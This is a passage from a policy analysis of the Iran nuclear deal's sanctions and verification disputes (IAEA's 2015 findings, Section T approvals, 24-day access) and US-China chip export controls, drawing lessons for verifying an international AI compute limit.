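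Supporters of the policy wanted this. In April 2019, The Wall Street Journal's *Build an Iranian Sanctions Wall* (2019), an opinion article also published by FDD, noted that some Democrats had promised to return to the deal and argued that Trump could stop them by acting now. In July 2020, an article in inFOCUS (2020), also on FDD's site, called for a stronger "sanctions wall of deterrence" that would keep companies out of Iran even if the United States rejoined. After Joe Biden won that year's election, Axios' *Trump administration plans "flood" of sanctions on Iran by Jan. 20* (2020) cited two Israeli sources as saying that the administration expected a "flood" of new sanctions to make a return harder. *US Plans to Sanction Iran Every Week Until Biden's Inauguration* (DeCamp, 2020) reported that Elliott Abrams, Trump's envoy for Iran, confirmed that more sanctions were coming but played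 down any link to the change of administration.

Critics used the phrase "sanctions wall" too. *Getting Back into the JCPOA*, a memo by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group that supported the deal, said the Trump-era sanctions were "non-nuclear" in name only and urged Biden to treat them as nuclear. NIAC cited the talk of a wall and a flood as proof of what Trump's officials and their allies intended. However, "flood" came from the Israeli sources, and the passage NIAC quoted about the wall came from the inFOCUS article, so neither phrase is an official's public admission.

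### Sorting the sanctions in Vienna

Talks on restoring the deal began in Vienna on 6 April 2021. Iran refused to meet the Americans, so European diplomats carried messages between two hotels. One working group dealt with the sanctions the United States would have to lift and another with the nuclear steps Iran would have to reverse.

Iran began by rejecting the labels that separated nuclear sanctions from other sanctions. Its foreign ministry demanded the removal of all "imposed, re-imposed & re-labeled sanctions", according to *Only path for US to rejoin JCPOA is full compliance* (2021) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. Iran's mission to the EU counted about 1,600 sanctions since the US withdrawal and claimed that Trump had imposed them to kill the deal and force Iran to renegotiate it. The mission argued that they were therefore all nuclear sanctions, whatever their "tags", according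 to Pan-African News Wire's *Iran Terms All Sanctions as ‘Nuclear', Says They Must be Removed* (2021), which reprints a Press TV report.

This argument had some force, since many of the sanctions in Annex II were also called "nuclear-related" because of their purpose. In 2012, for example, a ban on buying Iranian oil counted as a nuclear sanction because it was meant to extract nuclear concessions. Iran could argue that a terrorism designation the United States had issued to block the deal should be classified by its purpose too.

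Iran's position was weak because it covered every sanction imposed after a certain date. It would have included sanctions on two men involved in the 2007 abduction of Robert Levinson, a former FBI agent, though those sanctions have no obvious connection with the deal. Axios' *U.S. presented Iran roadmap on sanctions relief in Vienna talks* (2021) reports that the Biden administration called the demand to lift all of the roughly 1,500 Trump-era sanctions a non-starter.

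However, American officials also refused to rely on labels alone. At the 9 April briefing, the U.S. State Department official accused the Trump administration of relabelling nuclear sanctions as terrorism sanctions to constrain its successor. "The label itself doesn't always give the answer," he said, so the Biden team would have to examine each sanction and lift those inconsistent with the JCPOA and with the benefits Iran could expect from it. A reporter objected that almost any sanction, even one over missiles, could reduce those benefits. The official replied that the deal described the benefits, and that some sanctions would not meet the test.

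On 21 April a U.S. State Department official said the United States had given Iran examples of sanctions it would lift, sanctions it would keep, and difficult cases. The difficult cases were mainly sanctions that the Trump administration had justified by citing terrorism or another permitted ground but had imposed, in his view, to prevent a return to the deal. He said that motive was one factor in judging them, but not the only one. He declined to say how many sanctions fell into each group, and Iran had not agreed to any of the groups.

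In *‘Poison pill sanctions’ are hard for Vienna negotiators to swallow*, O’Toole (2021) thought the sanctions on the central bank, NIOC and the tanker company were the most likely to be lifted, because Iran needed those institutions to export oil openly and receive foreign currency for it. O’Toole, a former senior adviser in the Treasury office that administers sanctions, expected those on Levinson's abductors to stay. Bank Sina was a harder case. It was on the 2016 relief list, but it was far from Iran's largest bank, and the Treasury had sanctioned it in October 2018 for supporting the Basij, a militia under the Revolutionary Guards. Keeping it on the blacklist would take away part of what Iran had been promised without wrecking the economic bargain.

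The American test also left many sanctions in place. In June 2021 Secretary of State Antony Blinken told senators that he expected hundreds to remain after a return to the deal, including some imposed under Trump, according to The Iran Primer.

### The Revolutionary Guards and proof of relief

By April 2022 the talks had stalled over the US terrorist listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Trump administration had designated the Guards a Foreign Terrorist Organization in 2019, the first time the United States had listed part of another state's military. Iran wanted the listing removed along with the other Trump-era sanctions, but the United States insisted that the listing was not nuclear-related, as Al-Monitor's *Iran nuclear negotiations at stalemate over IRGC terror listing* (2022) reports. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Says Iran Must Address its Concerns for Sanctions Relief* reports that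 a State Department spokesperson said Iran would have to address American concerns beyond the JCPOA if it wanted sanctions relief beyond it.

The American case was much stronger for the Guards than for the central bank. The Guards were not among the institutions that gained US relief in 2016, and the United States had kept other sanctions on Iran's armed forces throughout the deal. There was also a genuine dispute about the Guards' activities abroad before Trump took office. Iran could point out that the United States listed the Guards after withdrawing from the deal, during its campaign to force new negotiations. But the United States had never promised to delist the Guards, so restoring the 2016 position did not clearly require it to do so.

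Iran also wanted to check that any relief was real before it reversed its nuclear work. The source quoted by Eurasia Review said verification would take at least three to six months. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, defined verification as selling oil officially and under normal conditions and receiving the money, according to the Crisis Group, which researches conflicts. The U.S. State Department official rejected lifting all the sanctions before Iran acted. He said the United States would lift the sanctions, and Iran could leave the deal if it felt short-changed.

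Under the JCPOA, IAEA inspectors checked Iran's nuclear steps, but no equivalent body checked whether sanctions relief worked. The United States could sign every necessary document, and foreign banks might still stay away because they feared the remaining sanctions. According to O'Toole, the United States could use licences and waivers to neutralise the central bank's terrorism designation without removing it, but a large foreign bank might still refuse to deal with an institution with that label. Iran wanted complete removal for this reason. It also sought a written guarantee that a later president would not withdraw again, which the American official said nobody could give.

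An agreement that promised access to AI chips would face the same difficulty. A government could lift its ban on selling chips to a Chinese company, but suppliers might still refuse to sell if the company remained on another blacklist. The company's purchases would then be better evidence of relief than the regulation that lifted the ban.

### Evidence of a pretext

When the Biden administration examined its predecessor's sanctions, it had several kinds of evidence to consider, and some were easier to judge than others.

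The easiest test was whether a new sanction hit a target named in the deal, since anyone could compare the Treasury's designations with Annex II. Iran's central bank, the National Iranian Oil Company and Bank Sina are listed there, but Robert Levinson's abductors are not. A match does not prove bad faith, because if listed banks had been immune from sanctions on new grounds, Iran could have sent money to militias through them without risk.

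A sanction's economic effect was a better guide to how much it changed the bargain. A designation that stopped all payments for Iranian oil took away the main benefit Iran had received, whereas one that froze a single official's assets took away almost nothing. This test requires no proof of motive, which is probably why American officials could use it without conceding Iran's whole argument. But it can miss a pretext, because a government could impose many small sanctions in bad faith, each with little effect on trade.

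The timing of the sanctions was weaker evidence of motive. The Obama administration imposed missile sanctions in January 2016, one day after sanctions relief began, but it had reportedly delayed them to complete a prisoner exchange with Iran. The United States sanctioned Iran's central bank in September 2019, the same month as an attack on Saudi oil facilities that Washington blamed on Iran, so the date is as consistent with a response to Iranian conduct as with a plan to obstruct Democrats. The oil designations of October 2020 are harder to explain as a response to Iranian conduct, because they came just before an election whose winner might return to the deal, and the United States justified them by citing a relationship with the Guards that it had alleged eight years earlier.

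Statements of purpose can be stronger evidence, depending on who makes them. The articles advocating a sanctions wall show that the strategy existed, but not that officials adopted it. The Israeli sources were anonymous, and Abrams disputed their account of the motive. In 2021 the State Department described the Trump administration's intent as "self-avowed". The Biden administration had a political interest in blaming Trump, but it was also conceding, during a negotiation, that the United States had misused a legal category. That concession gave up some bargaining power, which makes it more believable.

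The United States could best defend a designation by citing new conduct, such as a recent arms shipment or payment, because the designation would then have had a basis independent of the deal. The accusation that tanker-company staff worked with Hezbollah on oil deliveries to Syria was at least specific. O'Toole thought there was clear evidence that the central bank had supported groups on the US terrorism list, but he also listed the bank among the most obvious candidates for sanctions relief, because its designation would ruin the deal.

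Both judgements can be true, because a government can have good evidence of misconduct and still act on it only to wreck an agreement. If the parties argue only about whether the accusation is true, they will miss this kind of pretext. A better test is whether the government would have imposed the sanction if the deal had not existed. O'Toole came close to this test when he observed that a President Hillary Clinton might well have imposed many of the same sanctions. The missile sanctions do well on it, since Obama had imposed similar ones. The layered designations of 2020 do worse, because their largest effect depended on a return to the deal.

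### How the dispute ended

Iran had already responded to the US withdrawal by exceeding the nuclear limits. Its stockpile of enriched uranium passed the permitted 300 kilograms in July 2019, and by April 2021 it was enriching to 60%, above the agreed limit of 3.67%. Press TV (2021) presented these steps as Iran's right under paragraph 36. Britain, France and Germany disagreed and began the dispute procedure in January 2020, but within three weeks the parties extended the discussions indefinitely (Iran Watch, *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*).

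Later that year the Trump administration claimed that it could still trigger snapback, even though it had left the deal. The Security Council did not recognise the claim, according to The Soufan Center's *U.S. Election Roils Iran Policy* (2020). The Biden administration withdrew it in 2021, the Crisis Group reports. The Vienna talks ended in 2022 without agreement on the difficult sanctions. *Snapping Back and Looking Forward* (Ford, 2025) describes the deal as "in tatters".

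On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council of significant non-performance by Iran, citing its nuclear activities. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief won four of the Council's 15 votes, and the old UN sanctions returned 30 days after the notification. Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid, partly because they thought the Europeans had not followed the dispute procedure or kept their own promises. The Council never had to decide whether the American terrorism designations were genuine. The EU then restored its own sanctions on Iranian oil and Iran's central bank on openly nuclear grounds. The United States had also labelled the bank a funder of terrorism.

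## How were Iran's claims of non-nuclear military work checked?

Iran also claimed exemptions under the nuclear deal, saying that some of its military research had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. The United States said the same of some of its sanctions. Iran's research involved fast detonators, explosive tests and computer models. Armies use all of these for ordinary weapons, but a state also needs them to design a nuclear bomb, so the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had to judge what the work was for. The parties to a compute limit would have a similar task if one of them said a large training run was for its army.

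### The IAEA's 2015 investigation

From 2002 the IAEA became increasingly concerned that Iranian military organisations were secretly working on a nuclear warhead. On 14 July 2015, the day the parties concluded the JCPOA, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a "road-map" to settle the matter by the end of the year. Iran sent written explanations in August, the IAEA replied with questions in September, and experts from both sides then met in Iran. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) compares Iran's explanations with satellite images, samples, site visits and information from other governments.

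The IAEA suspected Iran of working on an implosion bomb, in which ordinary explosives surround a uranium core and go off at many points almost at once, squeezing the core evenly. Iran admitted to some of the suspected activities and denied others.

| Subject | Iran's explanation | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building at Parchin | Storage of chemicals for explosives | Failed | Satellite images and samples |
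| Fast detonators | Safer handling of explosives, later oil drilling | Unresolved | Accident lists, test results and dates |
| Multipoint initiation of explosives | Conventional munitions | Unresolved | Devices that Iran showed to inspectors |
| Computer models of a nuclear device | No such work took place | Failed | Information from other governments |
| Computer models of high explosives | Conventional weapons, too sensitive to discuss | Unresolved | Iran offered none |
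| Gchine uranium mine | Activities as declared | Held up | An inspection visit |

The IAEA had information that Iran installed a large cylinder at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, in 2000 and then put up a building around it. The cylinder matched the design of a chamber for containing the explosion of up to 70 kilograms of explosives. That is enough for hydrodynamic tests, in which explosives compress a dummy bomb core while fast instruments record whether it compresses evenly. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives.

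If Iran's account of the building was true, the building should have contained chemical residue, and there was no obvious reason for a large cylinder to have been there. Samples from September 2015 contained no explosive compounds or ingredients that would point to long-term storage. In October, Iran disputed the satellite images with its own aerial photograph. The IAEA then obtained new images from several sources, including a commercial one, and these supported earlier signs of a large cylindrical object at the site in the summer of 2000. The IAEA concluded that its information did not support Iran's account.

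That conclusion did not prove that Iran had tested bomb components at Parchin. When Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, visited on 20 September 2015, he saw no cylinder, but he saw signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section and a ventilation system that looked incomplete. The samples contained two particles that appeared to be processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there.

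Iran had more than three and a half years to alter the site after the IAEA first asked to visit in February 2012. Satellites recorded much of what Iran did. It covered the building, replaced parts of its walls and roof, demolished five other structures and scraped the surrounding ground. The IAEA said this work had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had gone on there. The samples are also weaker evidence because the refurbishment could have removed any residue of stored chemicals along with other traces. Satellite images from 2000 are stronger evidence because Iran could not alter them.

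Iran's explanation for its detonators was harder to judge. An exploding-bridgewire detonator uses a sudden electric current to vaporise a thin wire, and its timing is so precise that several can fire within a millionth of a second of one another. The IAEA had information that Iran developed such detonators in 2002 and 2003. Iran said that its defence ministry had wanted a safer detonator to prevent accidents with conventional explosives. In May 2014 Iran listed five accidents, but the IAEA found that they did not fit the dates of the detonator programme and were unrelated to it. In October 2015 Iran listed six more that did fit the dates, but at least one did not seem to involve a detonator.

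Iran also said its oil and gas industry had needed the detonators since about 2007 for devices used in deep boreholes. It showed the IAEA some test results, and the IAEA accepted that such a use was consistent with specialised industry practice. But a need that arose in about 2007 cannot explain why Iran developed the detonators several years earlier. The IAEA noted that Iran had not explained the activities it was reported to have carried out between 2000 and 2003.

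The IAEA concluded that the detonators had features relevant to a nuclear bomb and that their civilian and conventional military uses were growing. It did not decide why Iran had made them. Inspecting a detonator could not show its intended use, because the same detonator works in a borehole or a bomb. Dated orders or budgets from 2000 to 2003 might have shown this. A government could similarly defend a training run by citing a genuine military user who became interested only after a company had planned the model. Its partners would then need to know both whether the military requirement exists and when it arose.

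Iran's explanation for multipoint initiation, a technique for setting off explosives at many places at once, was less plausible than its explanation for the detonators. Iran said it had wanted the technique for conventional munitions since the mid-1990s, and it showed inspectors several devices, some of which it had fired. It acknowledged work on flat and cylindrical arrangements but denied any work on hemispherical ones, although the IAEA had information about a large hemispherical experiment in 2003. Iran also confirmed that a foreign expert with a background in nuclear weapons had been in the country between 1996 and 2001, but said he was helping to make nanodiamonds. The IAEA found only "a small number of alternative applications" for the technique, but it did not rule out a conventional purpose.

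Iran said that no one in the country had ever modelled a nuclear explosive device on a computer. The IAEA found that Iran had done such modelling before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, although the calculations were incomplete. Some of the wording and parameters in the IAEA's information from other governments resembled those in published Iranian papers. Iran said the papers came from a doctoral student's work.

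Iran's response about its high-explosive models is the closest parallel to a national-security exemption. Iran said the models were for conventional weapons and that it therefore could not discuss them. The IAEA acknowledged that some models of this kind have conventional uses, and it reached no finding against Iran on them, even though Iran kept the work secret and supplied no evidence for its explanation.

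But inspection could also clear Iran of suspicion. In 2014 Iran let the IAEA visit the Gchine uranium mine under managed access, meaning with agreed limits on what inspectors could see. The IAEA found that the activities there matched what Iran had declared.

The IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear bomb until the end of 2003 and had continued some activities afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring certain skills, and it found no credible signs of such work after 2009. The IAEA's governing board adopted a resolution on the findings in December 2015, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* (2015).

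Iran faced no penalty under the deal for explanations that failed the IAEA's checks. The JCPOA required Iran to complete the steps in the road-map, such as answering questions and allowing the visit to Parchin, but did not require the IAEA to believe the answers. Iran completed the steps and received sanctions relief in January 2016. A compute agreement with the same wording would let a state meet its obligation to answer its partners' questions by giving an explanation that the evidence contradicts.

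### Section T: approval in advance

The negotiators found a way to avoid some of these arguments about purpose for future work. Section T of the deal's Annex I (UN Security Council, 2016) banned four kinds of activity that could help develop a nuclear explosive. Two of the bans had no exceptions. Iran could not use computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices or work on explosively driven neutron sources, which can start a bomb's chain reaction.

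The other two bans cover equipment with wider uses. One applies to multipoint detonation systems "suitable for a nuclear explosive device", and the other to suitable high-speed cameras and flash X-ray equipment for recording explosions. The Joint Commission could approve non-nuclear uses of this equipment, subject to monitoring.

Suppose an Iranian army laboratory wanted a flash X-ray camera to study how armour breaks, and the camera was good enough for nuclear work. The agreement banned such cameras by default, so Iran would have to apply to the Joint Commission before the laboratory designed or bought one. The Commission decided these requests by consensus, so the United States or any other party could block the application. If every party agreed, the laboratory could use the camera for the approved purpose under monitoring.

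This procedure makes a violation much easier to prove. In 2015 the IAEA could examine Iran's multipoint devices and still not know why Iran had built them, but under Section T it would not need to know. Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* points out that the deal accepted no use of the listed items without the Commission's approval, so any sign of them in current Iranian research would be a serious breach. By contrast, according to the same article, Iran could say it needed special metals for missiles, which the deal did not cover.

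However, Iran could still avoid applying by saying that its equipment was not "suitable" for a nuclear device. Blanc, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, notes in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (2017) that oil-exploration laboratories also use multipoint detonation systems. If Iran made that claim, the parties would have to argue about the equipment's technical performance, which inspectors can measure more easily than intent, provided they can reach the equipment.

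The deal also required approval for many imports. A government that wanted to let a listed dual-use item go to Iran for a civilian purpose had to tell the Joint Commission what the item was and where Iran would use it, and provide a certificate, signed by an Iranian authority, stating its purpose. A working group of the parties had up to 30 working days to decide, and one objection was normally enough to stop the sale. Iran also had to let the exporting government check how it used the item. An importer that lied about an item's purpose therefore had to convince the other parties before the sale and keep up the deception when officials visited.

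A compute agreement could copy Section T by banning every training run above the limit unless the other parties approved it as military. Anyone who discovered an unapproved run would only have to show its size to prove a violation. The threshold would also be clearer than Section T's term "suitable", because it would be a number of operations. But each state would need its rivals' consent for its own military projects, and would have to describe those projects to get it. The exemptions in the MIRI draft work in much the same way, though not for military projects.

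### The 2017 dispute over who could check

Section T requires approved equipment to be "subject to monitoring" but doesn't specify by whom. Section R, on centrifuge parts, and Section S, on other ways of separating uranium, both explicitly require Iran to let the IAEA verify what it is doing. Russia took the omission from Section T to mean that the IAEA had no authority over that section.

Amano said of this problem, "Our tools are limited," in a Reuters interview on 26 September 2017 that VietNamNet reprinted as *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal* (2017). Elsewhere in the deal Iran had promised to submit declarations, place activities under safeguards or provide access, but he saw no such promise in Section T. He asked the parties to discuss the matter in the Joint Commission and said that even clearer definitions of the technology would help.

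Two days later Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the UN, accused some countries of trying to "shield Iran from even more inspections" and complained that Iranian officials had ruled out visits to military sites (Iran Watch, *Ambassador Haley on IAEA Inspections*, 2017). Radio Farda reported that Britain, France and Germany also rejected Russia's interpretation.

Russia did not change its position. Lavrov (2017), in *Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov's Remarks to the Media*, said that nobody could strengthen a mandate that did not exist, and that any change would need the consent of Iran and all the other parties. He also objected to attempts to make the IAEA check military activities that did not involve nuclear material. His deputy, Sergei Ryabkov, told TASS that Section T was outside the IAEA's competence, but that Russia would present its view in the Joint Commission if others insisted on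 discussing it.

The Western reading of the mandate seems stronger. As Blanc notes, the deal itself, the Security Council resolution endorsing it and a resolution of the IAEA's board all gave the IAEA the general task of verifying Iran's nuclear commitments. The IAEA had also reported in August 2017 that it was verifying Section T. The deal's access rules cover any "activities inconsistent with the JCPOA", with no exception for weapons research. Russia's best argument is the contrast with Sections R and S, but that may only show that the negotiators left the methods unsettled.

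The parties could have agreed with Amano's complaint about tools without accepting Russia's argument. According to Blanc, the IAEA thought it could do 90 to 95% of its work on Section T under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access than ordinary safeguards do. For the rest, its technical staff reportedly wanted Iran to declare its past work and equipment, and wanted the parties to agree on detailed specifications for suspicious equipment.

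Blanc opposed both ideas. He expected any Iranian declaration to be incomplete and misleading, and thought a list of specifications might in effect permit work just below the thresholds. The objection to a list also applies to compute limits, because a state can plan a run slightly smaller than the ceiling. His objection to a declaration is less convincing. At Parchin, Iran's claim about chemical storage gave the IAEA something definite to disprove, and a false declaration of equipment could have done the same.

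Experts also disagreed about how much access to military sites mattered. *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal* (Albright and Heinonen, 2017) argued that the IAEA could not verify Section T without it. David Albright leads the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, and Olli Heinonen once headed the IAEA's inspections. *U.N. Nuclear Agency Counters Trump Objections to Iran Deal* (Manson, 2017) reported that Amano later said inspectors had visited every location they needed to and that people exaggerated the value of access to military sites. Blanc wrote that, at the time, nobody had credibly accused Iran of doing the banned work.

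Albright's Institute for Science and International Security later alleged, in *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, that Iran probably broke the ban on computer modelling after 2016. It also warned that cover stories for such modelling are easy to invent and hard to see through. The allegation needs caution, but the warning fits the IAEA's experience in 2015. A ban on one kind of calculation is difficult to check because a computer looks the same whatever it is calculating. AI training has this problem too, although very large runs at least need many chips.

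### Access to undeclared sites within 24 days

If the IAEA suspected banned work at a place that Iran had not declared, Section Q of Annex I gave it a way in:

1. The IAEA told Iran why it was concerned and asked for an explanation. The deal set no deadline for this stage.
2. If the explanation was inadequate, the IAEA requested access in writing. Iran could suggest another way to settle the concern, and the two sides had 14 days to agree.
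3. If they failed, the Joint Commission had seven days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by five votes out of eight.
4. Iran then had three days to carry it out.

The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU had five votes, enough to outvote Iran, Russia and China, so they could demand an inspection comparatively easily. It was harder for Iran to obtain an exemption under Section T, because that needed consensus. But if Iran still refused the inspection, the Western parties would have to use the deal's dispute procedure, which could take another 65 days, or 89 in total, before UN sanctions returned.

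Section Q also contained a national-security clause. Requests for access could not be "aimed at interfering with Iranian military or other national security activities" and had to serve only to resolve concerns about whether Iran was keeping its commitments. The clause limited the reasons for which inspectors could request access, but it did not put military sites off limits. If Iran objected that a request was really an attempt to learn about its missiles, the other parties could consider the objection and still vote for access. The IAEA also had to protect any confidential information it came across.

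The wait of up to 24 days mattered more for some activities than for others. Iran would have struggled to hide a large structure in that time. Removing a cylinder like the one at Parchin would probably have meant opening up the building around it, in view of satellites. Hiding work with uranium would also have been risky, because tiny traces can survive a clean-up. The IAEA found the two uranium particles at Parchin after years of alterations, although they were too few to prove anything.

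Much of the work covered by Section T would have been easier to hide. A team can remove a high-speed camera in an afternoon and delete a computer model even faster. The IAEA had information that when Iran halted its weapons programme in 2003, it cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces to leave little evidence of the work. It also had reports that Iranian researchers had used substitutes for nuclear material to avoid contamination. Such experiments leave no uranium for inspectors to find, so 24 days could be enough time to remove the evidence. A hurried clean-up might look suspicious on satellite images, but as at Parchin, the images might not show what had been inside.

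The same delay would do far more harm under a compute limit. In 24 days, the 100,000 chips that a state labels "national security" in the earlier example could perform about 8.3×10^25 operations, or 83 times the MIRI ceiling. The state could finish a prohibited run, copy the model elsewhere and delete the records while its partners were still waiting to enter. Inspectors would need records that were made before they asked to visit and that the state could not erase.

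### Inspections since June 2025

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that, as of 19 November, Iran had not let the IAEA into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. A second war began in February 2026. In November the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that the agency had received no information about Iran's declared nuclear material and facilities, except for the Bushehr power plant, and so could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) also quotes an Iranian deputy foreign minister refusing access to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the interruption of inspections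 confused the victim with the aggressor, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

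## Are chip export controls exempt security measures?

The United States and China already disagree about which controls on AI chips count as security measures. They agreed to several trade truces in 2025 and 2026, and each accused the other of undermining them with new export controls. The government imposing a control usually said that the control protected national security and that the truce did not prohibit it. Iran made similar complaints about American sanctions, but in the dispute between the United States and China, both sides impose the disputed measures, and the restricted goods include the chips that a compute limit would count.

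### From Geneva to Busan

On 12 May 2025, after talks in Geneva, the United States and China announced that they would suspend most of the tariffs they had imposed on each other that spring. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The joint statement contained no American promise about export controls.

The next day the US Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls. It presented this guidance as an application of existing rules, reasoning that Chinese firms had probably designed or made such chips with American technology and without a licence. China's commerce ministry said the guidance seriously undermined the consensus reached in Geneva. The department soon dropped the words "anywhere in the world", but the ministry still called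 the measure discriminatory.

Donald Trump said on 30 May that it was China that had "totally violated" the agreement. His officials complained that Beijing was slow to approve exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. China had imposed controls on seven of them in April, as tensions rose over Trump's new tariffs, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). If those controls were a countermeasure, China had promised to suspend or remove them. But China had justified them on grounds of national security and non-proliferation, and it kept the licensing system. The text favoured the United States on Huawei, because the United States had promised nothing about export controls. Whether China had violated the agreement on rare earths depended on what counted as a countermeasure, which the joint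 statement did not define.

The next dispute began on 29 September 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its Affiliates Rule. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that exporters may not supply without a licence. The new rule extended the restrictions to any company in which listed firms together hold at least half the shares. BIS said that listed firms had been creating new companies to get round the list, according to Mondaq's *BIS Publishes 50% 'Affiliates Rule'* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the rule closed loopholes that had undermined national security, according to Mondaq's *BIS Significantly Expands Restricted Parties Through A New "50 Percent" Rule* (2025). China's commerce ministry complained that the rule hit thousands of Chinese companies and was one of a string of restrictions imposed less than three weeks after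 trade talks in Madrid.

On 9 October China widened its own controls on rare earths and added others on battery materials. It claimed authority over some goods that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese materials, and it extended restrictions to affiliates of listed firms, much as the United States had just done. It would review case by case any application to use the materials for AI research with potential military uses. China said foreign companies had been passing its rare earths to military users. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called the controls a grab for power over the world's supply chains, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff.

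After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended its October controls, each for a year, according to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025). BIS kept its power to add affiliates to the list by name, so it could still restrict any subsidiary without breaking the agreement.

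### What the suspension says about the label

In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two governments' truce would be extended by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to match. On 9 November China also extended the suspension of its rare-earth controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). BIS has not withdrawn or revised the Affiliates Rule, which will return in January unless BIS acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

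Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension. BIS did not claim that listed firms had stopped using subsidiaries to evade export controls. The United States had called this loophole a danger to national security, then agreed to leave it open for 14 months in return for minerals. China can reasonably cite this as evidence that the rule was a bargaining tool.

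The exchange is weak evidence of a pretext, however, because the minerals are a security interest too. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that rare earths go into precision-guided missiles and drones. A government can sincerely fear chip diversion and still accept more of it to keep its weapons factories supplied. But the exchange weakens any later claim that such controls are beyond negotiation, because the United States has already negotiated over one.

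China's mineral controls offer a clearer way to separate the two categories. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and defence systems. It later suspended the ban, and on 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that a separate prohibition on exports to US military users remains in force. China has therefore bargained over the countrywide ban while keeping the military one. American factories can buy gallium during the suspension, but China has to trust, or check, that none of them passes it to a weapons maker.

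### Sorting civil from military chips: the H200 rule

The United States tried to draw a similar line for chips in January 2026, when BIS set conditions under which it would consider each licence application to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. Trump had announced in December 2025 that he would allow such sales. The H200 was released in 2024, and many of the largest AI clusters still use it. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) put it about 30% ahead of the best Chinese chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C.

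| Condition | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on customers and assurances of no military use | Who the buyer is and what it has promised | What the chips do after delivery |
| Outside testing of the chips on US territory | That the chips are no more powerful than the rules allow | Who will use them |
| Sales to China of at most 50% of sales to US customers | The largest amount of capacity that China can gain | How China divides it between civil and military work |

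The United States also takes 25% of the sale price, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*. The payment has nothing to do with whether a buyer is civilian, and it makes the other conditions look less purely motivated by security.

Only the first condition concerns military use, and it is the hardest to check. Suppose Alibaba buys H200s and keeps a promise that no military customer will use them. It could use them to train the next version of Qwen, which the Chinese military also wants, so the military would still benefit from the chips.

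The volume limit doesn't depend on knowing what the chips are for. Even if every buyer lied, it would cap how much computing the Chinese military could gain. Phillips-Robins similarly argued in December 2025 that the number of chips sold mattered more than the decision to sell them. But the American limit is loose. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Reuters reporting relayed by *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China* on the blog Tech Trenches. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100. At the rate assumed in the earlier example, 75,000 of them would pass the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours and reach 10^26 FLOP in 39 days. The limit is also a proportion, so it rises whenever American customers buy more.

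The system has had little practical test, so nobody can yet tell from experience whether the buyers' assurances would hold. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Beijing told its companies to pause their orders and buy Chinese chips. Brookings reports that China approved some imports, with its own conditions to protect its push for self-reliance.

### Checks after delivery

Once a chip has left the United States, BIS relies on visits, company records and the threat of cutting off further supplies. American officials can ask to check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be, but a visit can't show what a chip has computed. In China, officials need the commerce ministry's cooperation to make these checks. Under a policy adopted in October 2022, BIS can restrict a buyer if its government delays a check for 60 days, and can add the buyer to the Entity List after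 another 60 days.

Chips also reach China without a licence. The Justice Department has charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with helping to send servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. He has pleaded not guilty. The Business Times' *The tough AI questions looming over the Trump-Xi summit* calls this the most prominent of several smuggling cases. It also reports that a White House official accused Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. China's government disputes the accusation.

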